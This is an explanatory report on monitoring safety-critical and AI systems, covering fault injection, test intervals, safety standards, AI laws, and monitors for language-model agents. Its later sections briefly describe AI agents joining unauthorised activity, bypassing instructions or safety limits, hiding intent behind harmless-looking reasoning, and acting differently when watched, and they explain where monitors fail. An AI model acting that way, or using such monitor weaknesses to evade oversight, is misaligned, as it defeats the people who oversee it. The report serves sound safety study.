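An injected disturbance may do no harm. Dario and colleagues point out that a network can handle a difficult image correctly, and that some faults have no equivalent among test images. If engineers add fog and the monitor raises no alarm, they should check that the network made an error before counting this as a miss.

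### Hidden failures and test intervals

People notice when a monitor starts raising constant false alarms, but not when it stops raising alarms. *Silent Blindness* (2026) makes this distinction by injecting faults into malware detectors themselves. It runs each damaged detector on the same 7,400 cases as the intact one and sorts the faults by their effect. It groups faults that cause both missed malware and false alarms with the misses, because the malware still gets through.

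Engineers can limit the time a dead monitor goes unnoticed by testing it regularly. Suppose a monitor fails at an average rate of λ per hour, and engineers test it every *T* hours and repair it immediately if necessary. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λ*T*. The failure is about equally likely at any point in the interval, so the monitor is dead for half the interval on average. This gives:

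average share of time out of action ≈ λ*T*/2

A monitor that fails on average once in 10,000 hours is out of action about 5 percent of the time if engineers test it every 1,000 hours, and about 0.12 percent of the time if they test it daily. These figures use the approximation λ*T*/2, where λ is the failure rate and *T* is the time between tests. The approximation works as long as λ*T* is well below 1.

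It also assumes that the test reveals every fault. If the daily test reveals only 90 percent, the undetected faults occur once in 100,000 hours and persist until someone replaces the monitor. Over a life of 10,000 hours, these faults alone disable the monitor about 5 percent of the time on average. Running the same test more often would not reduce that figure.

A windowed watchdog, which rejects signals that come too early as well as too late, can test itself by misbehaving on purpose. The procedure in Microchip's *Windowed Watchdog Timer*, documentation from the chip maker, has three parts:

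1. The program sends a signal too early. The watchdog should reset the processor, and if it doesn't, the program records an error.
2. The program sends a signal inside the permitted window and checks that the watchdog accepts it.
3. The program sends no signal. The watchdog should again reset the processor.

Start-up is the natural time for this test, because resetting the processor of a moving car could be dangerous. For a car that makes one-hour trips, testing at every start gives a *T* of one hour. But a server may run for 90 days without restarting, and a watchdog that fails at the same rate, once in 10,000 hours, would then not be working about 10 percent of the time.

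The self-test shows that the timer can reset the processor, but not that the right part of the program sends the signal during normal operation. If a timer interrupt kept Toyota's watchdog from triggering, as the plaintiffs' experts claimed, the watchdog could still have passed this test at every start. Finding that flaw requires stopping a task on purpose and checking whether the processor resets.

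### Changes that void earlier results

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against presuming that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. Updating the monitored model is such a change. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained activation probes on two language models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Duan measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example it should flag higher than one it should not. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases after fine-tuning (further training on new data), but in only 1 to 3 percent after quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely). Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning.

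A probe can keep its AUROC and still stop working properly, because AUROC ignores the alarm threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and therefore AUROC, stays the same, but more harmless cases cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then replaced the models with later public versions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and Duan's criteria would have flagged none of the 18 comparisons.

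The largest increase in the false alarm rate was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms a day to 151,000. The one large decrease, after an update to Mistral-7B-Instruct, was more dangerous because the share of harmful prompts the probe detected also fell, from 74 to 37 percent. The probe raised about a twentieth as many false alarms as before, which an operator might take for an improvement.

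Operators can correct the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold. In nine comparisons, this brought the average rate back to within 4 percent of its target. To measure how many harmful prompts the probe now misses, operators also need known harmful examples. Duan recommends a repair that converts the new model's internal values back towards the old ones. It restored AUROC in all 111 cases that needed it, but when Shire and Kim tried one version, the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

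A monitor's test results may no longer hold when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. Testers can learn little from trials on dry roads about how the monitor will work in snow, or from trials in English about how it will work in Thai.

Moving the threshold changes both error rates. If engineers saved the monitor's scores from the earlier trials, they can recount the misses and false alarms without rerunning the trials. But if they choose the new threshold because it gives no misses in those trials, they need fresh trials before they can apply the 3/*n* rule, because they fitted the threshold to the old ones.

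### Alarms that people ignore

Tests of the monitor alone don't measure whether people respond to its alarms. If a monitor catches 95 percent of failures but staff act on only one in ten of the resulting alarms, they respond to 9.5 percent of failures.

Maintenance staff largely ignored the A340's frequent fuel-computer fault messages. This was sensible, since the messages seldom mattered, but staff would also have ignored one that did. An update that multiplies a monitor's false alarms by 15 could lead staff to start ignoring its alarms within days, or to switch it off.

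An operator can measure the response to a monitor's alarms by injecting a fault without warning the staff and recording whether and how quickly anyone acts. The drill also tests whether the alarm reaches them.

### Failure estimates for each situation

Fault injection supplies failures on demand, but only ordinary operation shows how often they occur and where. CUBICS, the method from Herd and colleagues, turns operating records into a separate estimate for each situation, such as fog at dawn. The network can run in shadow mode, in which it processes real data without controlling the car. For each situation, CUBICS counts the network's successes and failures and calculates:

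estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (observations + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (observations + 2)

The added numbers stop a few observations from producing an extreme estimate. In the test data, a truck appeared on a foggy night only once, and the detector missed it. The plain success rate would be zero, but CUBICS gives 33 percent with an uncertainty of 0.67, meaning that almost nothing is known. If the car estimates an 80 percent probability of rain, CUBICS splits the observation, counting 0.8 of it as rainy and 0.2 as dry.

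The researchers applied the method to a detector's results for people in a public set of driving images.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share detected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks precise but doesn't show the poor result in fog. That result comes from only 22 observations, too few for a reliable estimate, but it is a reason to collect more data or keep the car off foggy roads.

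CUBICS never discounts old observations, so its estimates can be slow to change when a detector gets worse. It counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly ahead, and it has no estimate for situations that nobody defined. Adding conditions leaves less data for each situation, and ten conditions with three values each would make 59,049 situations.

The method estimates the detector's failures, but engineers could use the same formulas for a monitor by counting how many known failures it caught in each situation. In both cases they need an independent record of what happened. The researchers' test used human-checked labels. If engineers instead counted every hour without an alert as a success, each failure the monitor missed would raise the estimate of safety.

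## What do safety standards and AI laws require of monitors?

Functional-safety standards set targets for the share of hardware faults that checks must detect, and they require evidence that a monitor is independent. AI laws mostly require only that some monitoring takes place. Neither the standards nor the laws set a minimum detection rate for wrong outputs from a model without a fault. In a pedestrian detector, such outputs are probably the most common dangerous failures.

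### How a monitor earns credit

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours to reach SIL 1, and less than one per 100 million hours to reach SIL 4. Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out chip. The standard addresses design mistakes by prescribing development methods that become stricter with each level.

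A monitor counts towards the level through the safe failure fraction:

safe failure fraction = (safe failures + dangerous failures that a check detects) ÷ all failures

The table shows the highest level a designer may claim for a function that relies on a single processor, if half of that processor's failures are dangerous. These limits come from the more common of the standard's two methods.

| Dangerous failures detected | Safe failure fraction | Highest level |
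|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None |
| 60% | 80% | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 95% | SIL 2 |
| 99% | 99.5% | SIL 3 |

The same processor can therefore go from unusable to SIL 3 if its monitors are good enough. A second, redundant processor raises each entry by one level.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver can control it. The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to the strictest, D. Hazards below A are rated QM, which requires only ordinary quality management. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2019) applied the method to hybrid cars for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. It assigned ASIL D to unwanted acceleration in general, but only ASIL B to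 unwanted acceleration from a standstill.

### Limits on undetected faults

ISO 26262 sets two coverage targets for hardware. The first is for the share of faults that cannot cause the hazard by themselves, either because they are harmless or because a check catches them. The second is for the share of those faults that do not stay hidden. A failed monitor is a typical hidden fault, because nothing goes wrong until the main system fails too.

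| Level | Faults that cannot cause the hazard alone | Remaining faults that do not stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B (recommended) | 90% | 60% |
| ASIL C | 97% | 80% |
| ASIL D | 99% | 90% |

Suppose a processor develops 900 faults in a billion hours, all of them dangerous, and its monitor catches 99 percent of them but develops 100 faults of its own. Only 9 of the 1,000 faults can then cause the hazard alone, so the design meets the first target for ASIL D. If nobody ever tests the monitor, its 100 faults all stay hidden. They make up 10.1 percent of the remaining 991, so the design scores 89.9 percent and just misses the second target. A self-test that finds 90 percent of the monitor's faults would raise the score to 99 percent.

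The second target is easier to meet with a smaller monitor. If the monitor accounted for 50 of the 1,000 faults and the processor for the other 950, the design would score about 95 percent without any test of the monitor. A simple timer could therefore stay broken for years in a design that meets this target. Other parts of the standard also deal with hidden faults, so a designer could not rely on this score alone.

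### Splitting a requirement

A manufacturer may be unable to develop a complex function to the level its hazard demands. ISO 26262 therefore allows engineers to split one requirement between two redundant parts, which can have lower levels. This is called ASIL decomposition. ISO (2018) gives the rules in part 9 of the standard, which it marked for revision in July 2024. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two new levels must add up to the old one. An ASIL D requirement can become D and QM, C and A, or B and B.

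*A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks* (2022) describes a case similar to the car's detector. An emergency braking system needs ASIL B, but its camera and detection algorithm may not achieve that. The designers add a lidar with its own detection algorithm, so each of the two channels needs only ASIL A.

The split can also be uneven. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) describes a proposal to develop a highly complex control function under ordinary quality management and a simple "safety cage" to a higher ASIL. The cage monitors the sensor inputs independently. As in Simplex, the assurance is concentrated in the part that engineers can check.

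Each part of a split must be able to achieve the safety goal without the other, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. If they aren't, both keep the original level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. A split also does not relax the targets for random hardware faults. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, reports that some companies had applied the method in ways that did not fully match its intent.

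To prove that two parts are independent, engineers look for common-cause failures, such as a loss of power to both, and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one part causes the other to fail. For example, the detector's program might overwrite the monitor's memory. The safety consultancy exida distinguishes independence from the weaker "freedom from interference", which concerns only cascading failures. Memory protection between two programs can provide freedom from interference, but both programs still stop if their shared processor does.

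This analysis can show that a camera channel and a lidar channel share no parts, but not how often they fail together. A pedestrian almost hidden behind a parked van is hard for both to detect. The standard requires no measurement of such joint failures, so two ASIL A channels with separate hardware could still miss many of the same people.

Each part must achieve the safety goal alone, which also limits what a safety cage can do. If the goal is to avoid braking hard for no reason, a simple program can limit how hard and how long the car brakes. If the goal is to brake for pedestrians, the cage has to detect them itself, so it can no longer be simple. The same problem applies to newer kinds of network, such as transformers, the design behind most language models. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) considers ASIL decomposition for transformers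 and cites earlier work on checking at runtime whether redundant parts are independent and diverse.

### The three-level engine controller

German carmakers developed a well-known monitoring concept for electronic accelerators, called E-Gas. Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016), in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, trace its use back to the 1990s. Texas Instruments (2023), which makes chips for such systems, calls it a well-trusted architecture that designers may reuse elsewhere if it fits the purpose. It is a recommendation and not a law, according to *Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013). An engineer's blog post, Adventure's *EGAS Architecture Concept*, summarises its three levels:

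- Level 1 is the function itself. It reads the accelerator pedal, controls the engine and checks its own sensors.
- Level 2 monitors the function. It compares the inputs and outputs of level 1 and reacts if the result is not permissible.
- Level 3 monitors the processor. A physically separate unit sends questions to the processor, checks the answers, and can trigger a reaction by itself if they are wrong.

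Suppose the driver releases the pedal, but a programming error in level 1 makes the engine produce 150 newton-metres of torque. Level 2 calculates that a released pedal permits at most 20 newton-metres, and cuts the torque. If the processor is damaged and can no longer calculate correctly, level 2 might make the same error as level 1. Level 3 is meant to detect that damage. It also checks that the level 2 program runs its steps in the right order, so a timer interrupt that kept signalling after the program had stopped, as alleged in the Toyota case, should not pass this check.

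The guidelines require simple, robust monitoring and reactions that match the fault. The system may stop the engine only if no other controllable reaction is possible. It must also test its shutoff paths in every driving cycle, so a broken path should go unnoticed for one trip at most.

Becker and colleagues found 20 possible reasons a hybrid car's controller could demand too much torque. They list three-level monitoring as a safeguard against mistakes in the torque calculation and in the logic that chooses between competing requests. They also list hardware diagnostics for damaged circuits and periodic checks for corrupted software parameters. Their safe states include capping torque at its level just before the fault, responding more slowly to the pedal, and cutting torque to zero.

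They derived 260 safety requirements, which they present as illustrations and not as NHTSA policy. Of these, 171 came from the early phase of ISO 26262 that they followed and 89 came from additional methods, though later phases of the standard might have produced some of the 89 too. The safety goal for unwanted acceleration lists both the permitted acceleration and its duration as "TBD" (to be determined), so a manufacturer that follows the standard still has to choose the thresholds its monitor will use.

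### When nothing is broken

Level 2 is simple because the pedal position limits how much torque can be right. A pedestrian detector has no equivalent of the pedal.

ISO 26262 is about malfunctions, and according to ISO's description, part 9 does not address a system's nominal performance. A detector that has never recognised people wearing reflective strips has not malfunctioned in this sense. Its processor, memory and program work as designed, so the weakness is part of its nominal performance.

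The standard's list of ways to detect software errors includes range checks, plausibility checks, external monitoring and control-flow monitoring, which checks that a program's steps run in the right order. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviewed the list and found that machine learning doesn't affect range checks or control-flow monitoring. Engineers can apply both as before, since a network's program has steps and its outputs have ranges. But a pedestrian detector's network runs the same steps whether or not it finds the pedestrian, so control-flow monitoring detects a much smaller share of its dangerous failures than it would in conventional software. A manufacturer could follow the whole list and learn little about whether the detector's answers are right.

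Testing against requirements is also harder. Safety standards expect requirements that completely describe the intended behaviour. *Safely Entering the Deep* cites an earlier report that presents writing such requirements as the most difficult challenge for adaptive and AI systems. Nobody can list every appearance a pedestrian might have, which is one reason to use a trained network.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance when nothing has failed. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or unusual clothing, and try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and undiscovered. Some always remain undiscovered, so manufacturers must keep watching for new hazards after the cars are on sale. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable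 risk, and the standard contains no minimum detection rate for a monitor.

### Standards written for AI and autonomy

Several newer documents deal with AI or autonomy directly. They differ in how much they oblige a developer to do.

| Document | Edition or status | Role of monitors |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | First edition, December 2024 | Part of the safety measures during operation |
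| ISO/IEC TR 5469, all industries | January 2024, informative only | Conventional safety functions can protect equipment that AI controls |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, all industries | Part 3 still a committee draft in spring 2026 | Planned requirements, guidance and examples |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 | Measurements test whether the safety case still holds |
| ASTM F3269, aircraft | 2021 edition | Monitor and fallback limit the behaviour of a complex function |
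| EASA guidance, aviation | Second issue, March 2024 | Monitoring and a conventional backup can reduce remaining risk |

ISO/PAS 8800 connects the rules for malfunctions in ISO 26262 with those for inadequate performance in ISO 21448, and applies both to AI. Developers have to argue that the AI is safe enough and keep collecting evidence during operation. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

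ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI in functional safety. An AI can carry out a safety function, help engineers design one, or control equipment that a conventional safety function protects. A simple monitor matters most in the third use. Because the document is a technical report, it describes methods but doesn't impose requirements. BSI, the British standards body, still listed it as current in August 2026.

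Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements in its first part, which ISO/IEC registered in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance, including on conventional functions that protect systems using AI. The third part is a set of examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of it on 11 April 2026, and a committee draft can still change considerably before publication.

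UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case but leaves the design to the developer. The safety case must include measurements that would show if one of its claims stopped being true. For example, if the claim is that the detector finds nearly all pedestrians at 30 metres, the developer could count how often it first detects one at only 15 metres. Too many late detections would count against the claim even if no one had been hit. Such measurements come closer than a coverage figure to testing whether a monitor would behave differently if the system were unsafe. The developer still chooses the measurements and thresholds, so a weak choice could produce a monitor that never raises an alarm.

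ASTM F3269 started as a drone standard, and its 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. It relies mostly on the monitor, the switch and the fallback for assurance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that such designs are used to limit how much of the system has to be highly trusted. Its template aims to justify deploying an AI component behind a monitor, or at least to show that the monitor improves overall safety. The second claim is much weaker, since almost any monitor with few false alarms would satisfy it.

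Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, covers AI that assists people or works with them. It asks applicants to check during operation that inputs stay within the conditions the AI was designed for. Where developers cannot fully explain or verify the AI, real-time monitoring with a conventional backup is one way to deal with the remaining risk. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning the guidance into detailed specifications.

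### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies across industries. It puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay loans. Four of its articles concern monitoring:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and follow its operation. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.
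- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to notice anomalies and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.
- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backups.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

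These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One argument for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need for compliance were not ready.

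The Act leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own safety laws, so the articles do not apply directly to the car's detector. But the Act requires the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

A log is also not a runtime monitor, because it raises no alarm. Suppose a hiring tool starts to reject good applicants who took a career break. Article 12 would give investigators a record of the rejections, but someone would have to suspect a problem before reading it. The human overseer required by Article 14 could spot the pattern, but probably would not if they saw only the accepted applicants. The Act neither limits the share of wrong rejections that the overseer may miss nor requires the overseer to have evidence independent of the tool.

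A worthless monitor might violate Article 9, which requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is acceptable. A regulator could object that the monitor contributes nothing, but would have to argue this case by case because the law sets no numerical standard for monitors.

### What practitioners say is missing

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a study of monitoring in practice by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). The researchers held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' statements by topic. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

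Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Does its infrastructure provide consistent service? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and other rules? |
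| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

A watchdog belongs in the operational category and a plausibility check in the functionality category. Separating the two makes it harder to present evidence that a system runs steadily as evidence that its answers are correct. The categories describe what operators monitor, but not how reliably a monitor detects a problem.

The main gap common to all six categories is a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do when a monitor found an anomaly. For functionality, they lacked agreed performance baselines and thresholds for when a change should trigger a review. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, so many operators cannot calculate a monitor's miss rate. For security, the researchers add that a system might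 behave differently when it detects monitoring.

None of the gaps the report lists concerns a fault that disables both a system and its monitor. One participant raised a related problem about people, asking how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when there were many compliance failures. Rao and colleagues selected papers and participants for their relevance and did not run a survey, so the number of comments on a topic is weak evidence of its importance. The document imposes no duties on anyone, and its main contribution, according to NIST's *New Report*, is recording these challenges and expert views.

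### Should the law set a threshold?

The table compares what the main documents demand of a monitor.

| Document | Minimum detection rate | Independence | Covers wrong outputs when nothing is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Yes, for hardware failures | Engineers must analyse shared causes | No |
| ISO 26262 | Yes, for hardware faults | Engineers must prove it to split a requirement | No |
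| ISO 21448 | No, the manufacturer sets criteria for overall risk | No fixed test | Yes |
| UL 4600 | No, the developer sets thresholds | The developer must argue for it in the safety case | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Yes |
| NIST AI 800-4 | No, and it is not a rule | No | Yes |

The numerical limits therefore generally do not cover the failures characteristic of AI. The older standards, like the AI laws, set no figure for these failures, so the AI laws are not simply laxer.

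There are good reasons for flexible duties. A tumour detector and a film recommender need different coverage, and Rao and colleagues cite several researchers who say that effective monitoring depends on the use. They also quote a paper's claim that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A fixed coverage requirement could do harm if current technology cannot meet it. For example, the three runway monitors together caught less than half of the network's errors. If the law required 90 percent coverage, a developer could comply by rejecting nearly every image, or by testing the monitor only on errors that are easy to catch. Participants in the NIST workshops warned about this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less informative once people are under pressure to meet it.

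However, if a flexible duty requires a company to monitor but not to show what its monitor detects, the company can comply with a monitor that detects very little. Some participants told NIST that competitive pressure discourages monitoring and that customers may not pay for it, so many companies would have reason to choose the cheapest monitor that complies. A rule that rewards having a monitor also encourages the shift from safety to compliance that Rae and Alexander describe. The hardware targets in ISO 26262 have the opposite effect, because an engineer who has to claim 99 percent coverage needs evidence for the figure.

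A law could require that evidence without setting one threshold for every use. The provider would have to state which failures the monitor is meant to detect, its measured rates of missed failures and false alarms for each, the test conditions, and the components it shares with the system. The provider would also have to repeat the measurements after a material update. A regulator could then reject error rates that are too high for a particular use, and set fixed limits in fields where the measurements have become reliable. This would cost more than keeping logs, and operators who have no correct answers to compare the monitor's results with would first have to pay people to produce some.

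## How are deployed language models and agents monitored?

Operators monitor language models with tools that range from simple counters to a second model that reads every step. Counters give firm guarantees about narrow matters, such as how much an agent can spend. Monitors that judge what a model is doing cover more, but they make errors, and developers often don't publish the error rates. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, alarms reached staff weeks before anyone understood what they meant.

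Suppose an agent answers customers' emails for an online shop. A language model reads an email and proposes a tool call, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending a reply. An ordinary program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next call. The table lists the monitors the shop could add, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

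| Monitor | What it examines | What it shares with the model | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, steps and spending | A clock and counters | The harness | Almost none |
| Fixed rules | Each proposed tool call | The harness, and any facts the model supplies | Milliseconds per call |
| Activation probe | The model's internal values | The model itself | Almost none, but engineers have to train it |
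| Separate classifier | Prompts and replies | The text, and often the developer and training data | A noticeable share of the model's own |
| Second model | Reasoning or the sequence of actions | The record, and often the developer and model family | Can exceed the model's own |

### Limits on time, steps and spending

The harness can stop the agent after 30 seconds without a result, after 50 steps, or after £1 of computing. Because replies vary in length, a timeout works better on the gap between successive words than on the whole reply. A loop detector compares each call with the previous ones and stops the agent after, say, three identical calls in a row. These checks don't require judging language, so engineers can test them as thoroughly as a watchdog timer.

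Such limits can guarantee a maximum for some kinds of harm, which no learned monitor can do. If the harness blocks any refund that would take the day's total above £500, the shop can lose at most £500 a day in refunds, however bad the model is. The guarantee holds only if the model can't change the harness's running total or issue refunds by another route.

Simple counting also catches some faults more reliably than a language model reading the logs. In the fault-injection tests described earlier, a language model identified only 2 of 25 cases in which an agent kept repeating the same call. A loop detector that counts identical calls would catch every exact repetition, but it would miss an agent that rewords the same fruitless search at each step. It would also raise a false alarm for an agent that properly checks every minute whether a parcel has arrived.

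Step limits may also make failures rarer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that the agents in the July incident were more likely to join in unauthorised activity when they were allowed more reasoning. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do. But a tighter limit also cuts off legitimate work on hard tasks, and it cannot prevent a mistaken £40 refund, which takes only one step.

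### Fixed rules on tool calls

A rule can check an agent's tool call before the harness carries it out. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small programming language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (such as a proposed refund), conditions (such as an amount over £50) and a response (such as stopping the agent or asking a person). Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions by agents that run code, and every hazardous action in tests with embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. The checks took milliseconds.

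These results depend on who writes the rules and how well that author anticipates the hazards. Rules written by one of OpenAI's language models identified 87 percent of the risky code but only 71 percent of the hazards for embodied agents.

If the harness enforces a rule correctly, every call the agent makes obeys that rule. As with a Simplex gate, this guarantee holds whatever model proposes the calls. But the rule must not rely on facts that the model supplies. A rule that allows refunds only for damaged goods can't prevent improper refunds if the model fills in the field that says the goods are damaged.

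Rules are also poor at judging content. Suppose the agent is allowed to read customer records and send emails. It could email one customer's address to another using only permitted calls. A rule could forbid all emails once the agent has opened a record, but then the agent could hardly answer anyone. To stop only the harmful emails, a monitor has to judge what they contain.

### Activation probes

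A probe is cheap because the model has already done most of the work. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model produces long lists of internal values. The simplest probe multiplies each value in one list by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here the *h*s are the internal values, the *w*s are the weights, and *b* is a constant. A score above the threshold raises an alarm. With 8,000 values, the probe needs 8,000 multiplications per token, whereas a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 100 billion. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using about a millionth of the computation.

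Long texts are a problem because the probe has to combine many token scores into one decision. If it averages them, 20 harmful tokens in a text of 100,000 account for only 0.02 percent of the scores and may not noticeably change the average. If it takes the highest score, every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per token would produce a false alarm on about 9.5 percent of harmless 100,000-token texts.

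Google DeepMind developed probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probe designs failed to generalize from short inputs to long ones. New ways of combining a probe's scores helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns. The work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

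A probe shares more with the monitored model than any other monitor does. If the model does not represent a request as dangerous, its internal values may contain nothing for the probe to detect. Updating the model can also make the probe less accurate. In the earlier example, one update raised a probe's false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 15 percent.

### Separate classifiers of inputs and outputs

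A classifier with its own weights doesn't depend on the main model's internal values. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two such classifiers that Anthropic built to detect requests for help with dangerous weapons. The developers listed the kinds of content to permit and forbid, and language models generated training examples from the list. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

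Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get forbidden answers. The model answered 86 percent of them without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the harmful answers. The classifiers also increased the computing required by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

That increase amounts to 3,800 more refusals per million requests, and nearly all of them are mistakes if dangerous requests are rare. Anthropic can accept this more easily than a carmaker could accept needless braking, because a mistaken refusal usually only annoys the user.

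If the classifiers flag nothing, that is evidence only about the content they were trained to detect. A reply that recommends ten times the right dose of a common medicine would pass, because it has nothing to do with weapons. Separate weights also do not make the models' errors independent, since different models often make the same mistakes.

### A second model that reads the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends using an automated monitor, alongside other safety methods, to read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of intended misbehaviour. The shop's agent might write "the customer has no receipt, so I will mark the item as damaged" in its reasoning, while the refund itself would look normal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective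 than reading only actions and outputs.

To measure this, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, the monitor has to work out how the model reached its answer.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to detect some feature of the result, such as a deliberate flaw in a program.

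Their score multiplies the share of problem cases that the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it passes. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0, and one that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.25. The score does not show which kind of error is more common. A monitor that catches 90 percent of problems and passes 99 percent of harmless cases scores 0.89. One that catches 99 percent of problems and passes 90 percent of harmless cases gets the same score, although it raises ten times as many false alarms. OpenAI has released several of the tests, with code for computing the score, but left out some that use private or restricted data.

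Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. An operator can therefore use a smaller model that reasons for longer, which has similar ability and is easier to monitor but uses more compute.

The monitor is useful only if the model's written reasoning reveals what it is going to do. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore proposes a safety case with two parts. Developers would show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without written reasoning, because the monitor would then have nothing to read. They would also show that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability that written reasoning makes possible.

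Training can break the link between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text without changing what it does. The industry body Frontier Model Forum, in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), therefore advises developers to avoid training reasoning to "look nice" where they can, and to publish monitorability results with their models as standard tests become available. Developers can also grade reasoning by accident during training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses such a case at OpenAI in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and is concerned that companies may lack practices that reliably prevent these accidents before they affect several leading models.

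A capable model may also behave differently because it is monitored, and estimates that treat a monitor's errors as random do not cover this.

### Monitoring the whole sequence of actions

A monitor can also judge a series of actions together. OpenAI describes one in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). An internal model that could work alone for very long periods had taken unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had not revealed. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved. The company paused access to the model and added a monitor that checks the full sequence for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm.

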